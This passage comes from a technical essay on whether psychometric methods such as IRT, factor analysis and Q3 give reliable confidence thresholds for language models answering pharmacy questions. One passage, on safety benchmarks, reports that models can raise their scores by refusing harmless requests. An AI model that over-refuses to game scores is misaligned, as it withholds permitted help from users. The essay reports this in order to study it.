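hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The lowest rates in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

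The formula for the rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 11% doesn't mean that 11% of the model's answers are wrong. One has to combine the rate with accuracy to find how far a user can trust an answer. The table does this for four models, using their published scores. Its last column leaves out partly right answers. The two newer models were scored on the revised test, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others'.

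| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates in 2025, and Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than models of similar accuracy. But when it answered, it was right slightly less often than GPT-5. It declined to answer far more often, but it also had much less knowledge, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

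The 2026 models come closer to what supporters of abstention want. Claude Fable 5.1 knows more than Gemini 4 Carbon, but a user can trust Carbon's answers more. With one point deducted per wrong answer, Fable and Carbon score fairly close together, at 46 and 54. With nine points deducted, which suits a user who requires 90% confidence, Fable would score about −130 and Carbon about 18.

A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. Before the October revision, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and its score of zero would have placed it fourth in the original test.

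### What right-or-wrong scoring loses

The IRT models in most adaptive tests record only whether an answer was right, so they treat "I don't know" as an error. Suppose two models each get the same 60 of 100 questions right, but one guesses wrongly on the remaining 40 while the other declines to answer them. Both receive the same ability estimate and reliability threshold, even though the first would give the pharmacist 40 false answers and the second would give none.

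Right-or-wrong scoring can also hide most of the progress between two versions of a model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. If accuracy went from 56% to 60%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40% of all questions to 20%, but right-or-wrong scoring would show only the four-point gain.

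It can also place a cautious model's threshold far too low. At any difficulty, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = P(answers) × P(right if it answers)

Suppose a language model answers half the questions at some difficulty and gets 96% of those right. It has then answered 48% of all the questions correctly, so an ordinary IRT model would put its ability near that difficulty. With a discrimination of 1.5, the threshold for 90% accuracy would be about 1.5 units lower. A pharmacist who followed that threshold would avoid a range of questions on which the language model either gives a trustworthy answer or says it doesn't know.

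Leaving out the declined questions would create the opposite error. A model that declined everything it would have got wrong would have a perfect record, however little it knew, and its ability estimate would be far too high. It would be better to fit one curve for the chance that the model answers and another for the chance that its answer is right. But that requires an item bank built from the responses of models that were free to decline, and the records behind ATLAS contain only right and wrong answers. The adaptive test would also need a new rule for choosing items, because the usual one favours items that the model has about a 50% chance of getting right. A very cautious model declines nearly half of those and gets almost all the rest right, so its responses give little evidence of how hard questions must be before it starts to answer wrongly.

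### Whether self-assessment predicts correctness

Judging single questions depends on models having usable information about their own mistakes. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including science, mathematics, coding and several languages. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, as well as how much effort the task took and how able it was to do it. Four other ratings covered its understanding and matters such as how pleasant the task was.

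Confidence ratings were too optimistic and usually not the best predictor of failure. For most models, a low effort rating or a high ability rating was a better sign of a right answer. On a subset of tasks, one of these two ratings ranked a right answer above a wrong one 83% to 89% of the time in each of four models, compared with 50% by chance. Across all tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by about seven to ten points, though some of that gain comes from choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results.

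These figures don't fully test the claim about facts lying side by side, because they pool very different tasks. A model could score well on this measure by giving easy tasks high ratings and hard tasks low ones, yet still not distinguish a dose it would get right from one it would get wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognise that ratings may reflect which kinds of question are generally easy. Most of the predictive value remained after they controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source, so the signal is probably not just a judgement of difficulty.

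Self-assessment predicted mistakes in recalling facts better than mistakes in reasoning over several steps. No rating was consistently best for a given subject, but the best signals were more often confidence and ability for recall, and effort for reasoning. A pharmacist might therefore give more weight to a model's confidence about a drug's maximum dose than to its confidence about adjusting that dose for a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines.

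Models also have to act on their assessments. In another experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer everything, and still only 42% of the questions it chose to answer after considering its confidence, effort and ability. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52% to 53%, because it seldom declined, even though its ratings before answering were informative. An outside rule that rejects any answer below a chosen rating might therefore work better than leaving the decision to the model. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate shows how quickly such habits can change between generations.

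Training can improve the ratings themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues first told a model the user's required confidence and rewarded it with the scoring rule above, but it declined about equally often whatever the requirement. They did better by training it to state a probability p with each answer, and rejecting the answer afterwards if p was too low. One of their reward formulas is

R = 2p × correct − p²

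where *correct* is 1 or 0. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy.

A model with four billion parameters, trained on mathematics alone, had a calibration error similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, although it knew far fewer of the answers. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The result suggests that a model can learn to judge its own answers in one domain and use the skill in another. But good calibration isn't enough to judge single questions. A model that gets 10% of questions right and always states 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

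### Testing confidence in each domain

Defenders of domain testing reply that someone has to check the self-reports, and that one overall check can hide a failure. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for each of 700 drug answers. Of these, 600 concern adults and 95% are right, while 100 concern children and only 60% are right. In total, 630 of the 700 are right, or 90%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But a pharmacist on a children's ward who trusts the stated 90% will get a wrong answer four times in ten.

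The remedy is to sample the model's high-confidence answers in each domain and have a pharmacist check them. This gives the accuracy of the answers a user would rely on and the share of questions on which the model is too unsure to help. A hospital can set a pass mark for each. This is the direct sampling described earlier, applied after the model has filtered its own answers, and it still needs enough questions from every domain. Jackson and colleagues warn that even the 600 questions they published are too few for reliable results by domain.

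The check should also use the hospital's own instructions. AA-Omniscience explicitly invites models to admit ignorance, unlike a pharmacist's everyday question, so a model that readily declines to answer in the test may guess on the ward. A new version may also behave differently, as OpenAI's drop from 92% to 51% shows.

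## Whether one ability explains a model's answers

Unlike direct sampling, a reliability threshold works only if a model's knowledge is arranged in a certain way, because it uses the model's position on a single scale to predict how well the model will do on questions it hasn't been asked. For pharmacology, models that do better on some of the questions must usually do better on the rest, and the model being tested must follow this pattern.

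A single ability might explain differences between models across subjects as different as law and mathematics, or only within one subject. A test with a separate scale for each domain only needs each domain to be unidimensional, meaning that one ability explains the differences within it. Most of the research covers whole benchmarks, so it applies more directly to whether one scale could work for all domains.

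### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis starts with correlations. If many models take several tests, and those that do well on one usually do well on the others, the analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern. With one factor, a model's standardised score on a test is

x = λf + e

Here *f* is the model's position on the factor, *λ* is the test's loading (how closely its scores follow the factor) and *e* is everything particular to that test. If the *e* terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analysis starts with the correlations and estimates the loadings from them.

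A squared loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. In this example the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, an average of 65%. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so a single factor was almost certain to fit this example. With ten tests, ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations, so a single factor can fit badly.

Yoshio Takane and Jan de Leeuw proved in 1987 that factor analysis and a standard form of IRT are mathematically equivalent for right-or-wrong items. Ability corresponds to the factor, and discrimination to the loading. So if one factor can't reproduce the correlations among a set of items, a single ability θ can't account for the answers.

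Researchers must decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis keeps those that explain more variance than the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. The older Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that explains more variance than a single test does. Researchers then commonly use two measures to check how well the chosen factors reproduce the correlations between tests. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is zero for a perfect fit, and values up to about 0.06 are conventionally considered close. The comparative fit index (CFI) has a maximum of 1, and a good fit usually means at least 0.95.

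### One factor or several

Some of the best evidence for a general ability comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

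Models might share such a factor because of how developers train them. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) hypothesize that training to predict internet text is the main influence on performance, even across very different benchmarks.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. TriviaQA and GPQA look alike because both are question-answering benchmarks, but they were grouped under different factors. TriviaQA, where answering is usually a matter of finding the evidence, was grouped with document comprehension, and GPQA, which includes physics derivations, with graduate-level reasoning.

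This conflicts less with the one-factor result than it seems to. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and also required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. A single factor that explains 75% would not be enough, so applying their criteria to the ten-benchmark data would also have given more than one factor. Their tasks were also more varied, and included summaries and everyday conversation. Their method assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so it can't show whether models that are better at one of the eight skills tend to be better at the others.

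Safety benchmarks give clearer evidence against a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate ability on each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the results for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

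The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench benchmarks did worse on a third benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, so a model could raise its average over all eight by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

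The third factor, contextual harm, is less certain. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between them. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are the only two of the eight that score answers by searching for particular strings of text, so their scores may correlate partly because they share a scoring method.

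Refusing depends more on policy than on knowledge, so these results don't show that medical knowledge splits in the same way. But they matter for knowledge tests that count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, because there is no reason to expect how much a model knows to correlate with how readily it declines to answer.

### Six structures compared

The most thorough comparison is *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML), which uses individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. These are MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest problems from MATH, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

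The six benchmarks contain about 20,700 items, too many to analyse together. The researchers drew a small random sample of items from each benchmark, fitted six structures to the combined sample, and repeated this with up to 400 samples. They judged each structure by how well it fitted the correlations and how well it predicted held-out answers. The prediction column shows how often a right answer received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one, where chance is 50%.

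| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | CFI | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.34 | 95% |
| General | One ability for everything | 0.06 | 0.76 | 90% |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Correlated | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.80 | 73% |
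| Bifactor | A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.84 | 95% |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.89 | 77% |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, in which every item draws on two abilities at once:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀g + aₖsₖ + d)))

Here *g* is general ability, *sₖ* is an ability specific to benchmark k, and *d* is the item's easiness. For an item with a₀ = 1.5, aₖ = 1 and d = 0, a model with g = 1 and average specific ability answers correctly 82% of the time. If its specific ability is −1, this falls to 62%, and a test of general ability alone would miss the difference.

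The independent structure has by far the worst fit but predicts as well as the best structure. It fits badly because it treats success on MATH as unrelated to success on GPQA, when the two are correlated. It can still predict a model's next MATH answer, because the model's other MATH answers are enough for that. The relationship between domains therefore hardly matters to a user with plenty of answers in the relevant domain, but it does matter when the test has to use answers from other domains.

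The correlated bifactor structure, by contrast, fits best but predicts poorly. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures can fit accidental patterns in the correlations that don't recur. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the hierarchical structure is a restricted version of the correlated one with only nine fewer free values, yet it predicts far better, at 94% against 73%. With thousands of models, nine extra values shouldn't make predictions that much worse. The software may have had trouble estimating the abilities in the two correlated structures, so their poor predictions are weak evidence about how abilities are arranged.

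Nearly half of the bifactor structure's advantage in fit over a single general ability came from having more factors, whatever they represented. When the researchers shuffled the labels that assign items to benchmarks, its CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the single ability's 0.76. In tests of people, bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor, and Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models. None of the six structures reached the usual CFI standard, and all left some correlations between items unexplained.

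The abilities specific to each benchmark were hard to measure. Reliability is the share of variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between models, with 1 as the maximum. In the bifactor structure, it was 0.85 for general ability, 0.68 for the part specific to instruction following, 0.62 for the part specific to mathematics, and below 0.3 for the part specific to each of the other four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, the closest of the six to a test of broad knowledge, had a reliability of 0.69 when its score included general ability and 0.29 when it didn't. A short test can measure a model's overall strength much more reliably than it can measure whether the model's knowledge is better or worse than expected for a model of that strength.

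### What a mixed group of models does to the general factor

A general factor looks stronger when the models differ more in overall strength. Suppose ability in each of two subjects is the sum of overall strength, with a variance of 0.9, and an unrelated part particular to the subject, with a variance of 0.1. The two abilities then correlate at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

Now keep only models of similar strength, so that the standard deviation of strength is a third of what it was. Its variance falls to 0.1, and the correlation becomes

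0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5

A hospital choosing among this year's leading models is in the second situation, but most of the research describes the first. The 4,000 models on the leaderboard range from very small to fairly large. In Hardy and colleagues' results, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about one unit in general ability. Most of the specific abilities barely changed with size, but the one for MMLU-Pro rose by half a unit.

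Kearns (2025) tried to remove the effect of model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Across 19 tasks from BBH, the average correlation between two tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after subtracting the score that each model's size predicted. So size accounts for some of the general factor, but a good deal remains.

An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, gave two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But that analysis also put the scores through a logistic transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Using the transformation without the adjustment for size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The transformation,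 rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, so it is risky to read much into the number of factors in any one study.

The direct check would be to repeat these analyses on models of similar strength, but this is hard to do well because few leading models exist at any one time. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.77. Adjusting for size is a weaker substitute because models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in their training data and what they can do.

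Even when the general factor is strong, a single model can also be weaker in one domain than its general ability predicts, as in the earlier renal example. With a loading of 0.9, models' abilities in a domain have a standard deviation of 0.44 around the predicted level. With a loading of 0.76, the standard deviation is 0.65. Some of this spread is measurement noise, but both figures are well above the average errors of the short tests in the ATLAS study.

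A general factor shows even less about how evenly any model's knowledge is spread. Suppose every model scores 30 points lower on questions about children than on questions about adults. Scores on the two sets could still correlate perfectly, because factor analysis compares models with one another and removes each test's average. IRT can account for a weakness that all models share, since calibration gives the questions about children higher difficulties, but a single θ can't represent a weakness peculiar to one model.

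### Comparison with people

The idea of a general factor comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. A great many studies of mental tests have since found the same positive correlations. A widely used account, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, adds broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

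Language models show the positive correlations too, but their abilities don't seem to divide into the same categories as human abilities. Kearns reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into the human categories, using 591 models, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81, and a second factor that combined reading and writing with knowledge of particular subjects. Model size explained only a quarter of the variance in the general factor.

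Models and people can also fail the same task for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and scored close to the maximum once they could see their earlier moves. The models always had the full list of moves, yet several scored near zero on the hardest image version. GPT-5's score on one image version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers included a text description that added no new information.

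Across all three tests in the study, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in what was easy and hard for them. The other eight models showed little resemblance or the reverse pattern. The comparison included only 11 people, and newer models may be more like the two exceptions. Still, correlations among benchmark scores don't justify assuming that a model that can handle complicated renal dosing also knows the ordinary adult dose. We can assume this of a pharmacist because people usually learn these things in order.

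Even in people, a general factor doesn't prove that each person has a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the factor can appear without the ability. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 600 of them. Any two tests share about 360 skills, so their scores correlate at about 360/600, or 0.6, which is close to the 0.64 that Kearns found among the BBH tasks. Factor analysis would produce a single strong factor, though no general ability exists. For language models, the small skills might be separate facts and procedures from the training data, and training on more data would add to all of them together.

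Training after the first stage can also improve some abilities without improving others. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, models set up to follow instructions in a chat format were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, but slightly lower on general ability and about one unit lower on the ability specific to MuSR. The analysis compared existing models, so other differences between them may explain these results, and the MuSR result varied considerably with the choice of items. If the results are roughly right, a developer can raise one ability without raising the rest. An update could then improve a model's general score while its knowledge of pharmacology stayed the same or got worse.

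Thomson's objection matters less when the aim is to rank models, since a factor can summarise differences in a population without corresponding to anything inside its members. But the population has to be reasonably well defined, and Kearns doubts that it is for language models. Companies may release only the versions that do well in internal tests, and the set of models in use changes quickly. Factors found in one set of models may not reappear in the next.

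### Within a single domain

A separate scale for each domain avoids many of these problems, provided one ability explains the answers within the domain. Grouping questions under one name doesn't ensure this. BBH has a single published score, but Kearns found that correlations between its tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The highest was between two tasks that involve looking up properties of listed objects, and the lowest was between judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying. Parallel analysis suggested five factors.

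Answers that are mostly guesses correlate weakly even if the questions all measure one ability, so weak correlations don't always mean that a domain contains several. In Hardy and colleagues' data, GPQA had a reliability of only 0.29 even when it was modeled with its own ability. The language models got 30% of its four-option questions right on average, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so stronger models might show a much clearer common ability on the same questions.

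Benchmarks mix abilities partly because of their purpose. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) explains that developers of psychological tests usually start from a defined ability and write items whose answers should depend on it. In Federiakin's view, benchmark developers tend to treat items as a sample of everything in the subject, though they seldom say so. A fair sample of a hospital's drug questions would include recall, arithmetic and some law, and there is no reason to expect one ability to explain all three. Discarding items that don't fit, as MEDIRT did, gives a cleaner scale but narrows the subject it covers.

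An example shows what happens to θ when the items stay mixed. Suppose half the questions on renal dosing depend on recalling drug facts and half on arithmetic. A model has a recall ability of 1 and an arithmetic ability of −1. Every item has a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing, so the model gets 82% of the recall items and 18% of the arithmetic items right. The table shows, for three 20-item tests, the single θ that best fits the model's expected score, the 90% threshold calculated from that θ, and how often the model would be right on questions at that threshold.

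| Items in the test | θ | Calculated 90% threshold | Right at threshold: recall | Right at threshold: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 recall, 5 arithmetic | 0.44 | −1.03 | 95% | 51% |
| 10 recall, 10 arithmetic | 0 | −1.46 | 98% | 67% |
| 5 recall, 15 arithmetic | −0.44 | −1.90 | 99% | 80% |

The estimate changes by almost a full unit depending on which items are chosen, even though the model is the same. A pharmacist who used the first test would trust the model on arithmetic questions that it gets wrong about half the time. Adding more items in the same proportions would only make the wrong threshold more precise. Splitting the items evenly between the two kinds of question does not solve the problem either, because at the supposed 90% threshold the model would be right on 82% of questions, averaged over the two kinds.

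An adaptive test can make the imbalance worse. If the arithmetic items had a discrimination of 1 instead of 1.5, each would provide at most 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.56 for a recall item. Under the usual rule, the test would then choose recall items until well-matched ones ran out. θ would approach 1 and the threshold would approach −0.46, a difficulty at which the model gets only 37% of arithmetic questions right. Test designers can prevent this by fixing how many items come from each part of the subject. That keeps the mixture the same across tests, but the threshold still applies to neither kind of question.

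Factor analysis of the item bank might not reveal this problem. If most of the models used for calibration are about as good at recall as at arithmetic, the items will appear to measure one ability, even though this model is an exception. Person-fit statistics are meant to identify such exceptions by measuring how improbable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this approach on models they had prompted to be unusually cautious in only one category of harmful request. With 196 items and a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic detected 90% of the altered runs.

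It would work less well on answers from an adaptive test. Such a test favours questions that the model has a 50% chance of getting right, and if every question is like that, all patterns of right and wrong answers are equally probable. To find out whether the model has an unexpected gap, the tester has to include some questions that should be easy for it.

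## Whether answers are independent once ability is known

An adaptive test adds up the information from each answer as if every answer were new evidence, and stops when the total is high enough. Suppose two questions ask for the maximum daily dose of the same drug in slightly different words. A model that gets the first right will almost certainly get the second right, so the second answer adds very little information, but the test counts it in full.

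The sum is correct only under local independence. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, state this condition in terms of covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Their condition is that, among models of equal ability, scores on any two items must have zero covariance.

### How answers become linked

A model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Items written from one template, such as a dosing problem repeated with different body weights, all depend on whether the model follows the same procedure. A model that wrongly believes the liver clears a drug will probably miss every question about adjusting its dose for kidney function. If a tester asks several items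 in one conversation, the model may also carry an early mistake into later answers.

Items can even be linked by having the same correct answer. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 items from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It placed models and items on a map, where being closer to an item raises a model's predicted chance of answering it correctly. In a navigation task, the 145 items with the answer "No" clustered in one area and the 105 with the answer "Yes" in another, as would happen if some models favoured one answer.

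Two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of 250 items right on a task about humorous changes to names. One was about 30 percentage points better when the answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. In a separate experiment with 18 models, items grouped more strongly by correct answer when the scoring compared option letters than when it compared the options' full text. A pharmacist who types an open question would avoid at least the part of this effect that comes from the letters.

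### What linked answers do to precision

If a test has ten items with a discrimination of 1.5, all matched to the model's ability, their information adds up to 5.6 and the reported standard error is 0.42. If the items are really five identical pairs, they carry only five items' worth of information, or 2.8, and the true standard error is 0.60, about 1.4 times the reported one. A 95% interval built from the reported figure would then contain the true ability only about 83% of the time.

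ATLAS's stopping rule uses this simple sum, by which 20 such items are needed for a standard error of 0.3. If those items were ten identical pairs, the true standard error would be 0.42, and the test would need ten more pairs to reach 0.3.

Most links are weaker than this. Survey statisticians use a formula from Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, applies to AI evaluation:

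design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same group. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the standard error. For an ability estimate, *ρ* is the correlation that remains after accounting for ability. The formula holds when the items are about equally informative.

| Items per group | Correlation | Design effect | True standard error ÷ reported |
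|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.40 |

Groups of 20 items with a correlation of only 0.05 do about as much damage as identical pairs.

Adaptive tests are especially likely to include both items of a near-duplicate pair. The two items have almost the same difficulty and discrimination, so when one is the most informative item available, the other is likely to be nearly as informative. A random test of 41 items from HellaSwag's 5,600 would include both items of a given pair only about once in 19,000 tests.

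Links can also distort the item curves. If much of a bank concerns one passage, the fitted ability partly measures understanding of that passage, and the estimated discriminations of the items about it are too high. The test then selects those items even more often. The calculated 90% threshold is also too high, as in the earlier example of a wrong slope.

Miller measured the effect of grouping on accuracy scores, using models from Anthropic. Accounting for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, 1.88 times as large on MGSM (which repeats each mathematics problem in many languages), and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

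These ratios probably overstate the problem for IRT, because some passages are hard for every model and the items' calibrated difficulties already account for that. Local independence is violated only when a model does unexpectedly well or badly on a passage.

Direct sampling can avoid the problem. If a hospital draws 100 individual questions at random from its log, the usual standard error for accuracy on that log is correct, even when several questions concern the same patient. The hospital needs Miller's correction if it instead draws 20 patients at random and takes five questions about each.

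### Measuring dependence with Q3

The most common check is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. The analyst first fits an IRT model, then subtracts the predicted probability of a right answer from the actual score, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The difference is called the residual. If a language model has an 80% predicted chance on an item, its residual is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the language models. It should be close to zero for independent items, and it is 1 for identical ones.

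*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes a test for students, reports that researchers have used many different cut-offs for a worrying value, but that 0.2 is common. Two pairs of items in that test had values greater than 0.2 in size. One value was negative (−0.23), and the researchers dismissed it after considering the items' content.

A high Q3 alone is not enough to identify its cause. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies IRT to university grades, found more high Q3 values in simulated data when grades depended on two abilities instead of one. Two pharmacology items might therefore have a high Q3 because they are near-duplicates, or because both need arithmetic that the single ability scale leaves out.

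### Two findings from one leaderboard

Two ICML 2026 papers used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard and reached different conclusions about local independence. Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for ATLAS's five benchmarks. The percentile and the share of pairs in the table use an adjusted Q3, which subtracts the average value. The last column gives the average error in ability for tests with a target standard error of 0.1. That target should produce an average error of about 0.08.

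| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile | Pairs above 0.20 | Error in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% | 0.072 |
| ARC | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.089 |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.087 |
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% | 0.136 |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% | 0.138 |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and suggest that the exceptions share templates or topics. The errors give some support to this conclusion because they are largest on the two benchmarks with the fewest linked pairs, so linked pairs are probably not the main reason some tests miss their target. But the errors are measured against an estimate from the full bank, which contains the same linked items, so a mistake common to both estimates would not show up.

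Hardy and colleagues used the leaderboard's second version, which has six different benchmarks, and found leftover correlation between items under all six ability structures they compared. Instead of using Q3, they estimated how much leftover correlation they would have to allow between each pair of items for the structure to fit better, and averaged these estimates over 400 random samples of items. Every structure underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related.

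The findings are compatible because they mostly concern different pairs of items. ATLAS has a separate scale for each benchmark, so its Q3 values describe pairs within one benchmark, while much of Hardy and colleagues' evidence concerns pairs from different benchmarks. Near-duplicate items can't explain much of that evidence, because even with ten items per benchmark in each sample, a particular pair of BBH items would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of appearing together in at least one of the 400 samples. Hardy and colleagues point instead to tendencies that affect many items at once, such as how a model handles answer formats or favours certain options.

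The ATLAS result is the more relevant of the two for a test confined to pharmacology. However, Li and colleagues calibrated HellaSwag in 50 blocks of about 112 items and don't say whether they compared items from different blocks. The omission matters because 1% of pairs means about one linked partner per item if they compared items only within blocks, but about 56 if they compared all 5,600 items.

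### Why a mean near zero is weak evidence

Fitting pushes the mean of Q3 towards zero because it sets each model's ability to match that model's answers, which makes the model's positive and negative residuals nearly cancel. As a result, if some pairs of items are positively linked, other pairs tend to have small negative Q3 values.

A low mean Q3 can also hide strong dependence between some items. In a bank of 100 items made up of 50 pairs of identical items, only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 1%, are duplicates. If the other pairs' values average zero, the mean Q3 is 0.01. Half of this bank is redundant, yet its mean and its share of pairs above 0.20 are about the same as ARC's. ARC can't be this redundant, because only 0.2% of its pairs exceed 0.30.

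Positive and negative links can also cancel in the mean. In the navigation task, suppose Q3 is 0.2 for two items with the same answer and −0.2 for two with different answers. The mean over all pairs would be 0.004, the same as HellaSwag's. The true standard error would be 2.2 times the reported one for a test of 20 "No" items, but no larger than the reported one for a test with ten of each answer.

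The usual Q3 cut-off of 0.2 can miss groups of weakly linked items. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a mean Q3 of 0.027 within categories of harmful request and 0.004 between them, and treats both as safely low. But if a test took 20 items from one category, a correlation of 0.027 would make the true standard error 23% larger than the reported one.

The spread of Q3 is more informative than its mean. If HellaSwag's items were not linked and the 3,467 models were independent, the 99th percentile of Q3 would be about 0.04. Li and colleagues found 0.20, which chance alone would produce only with about 130 independent models. Either many items are linked, or the leaderboard has far fewer independent models than it appears to, or both.

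### Models that are copies of one another

Calibration treats each model as a separate test-taker, but many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes results look more precise than they are. Their coarsest grouping of the models has only 54 families.

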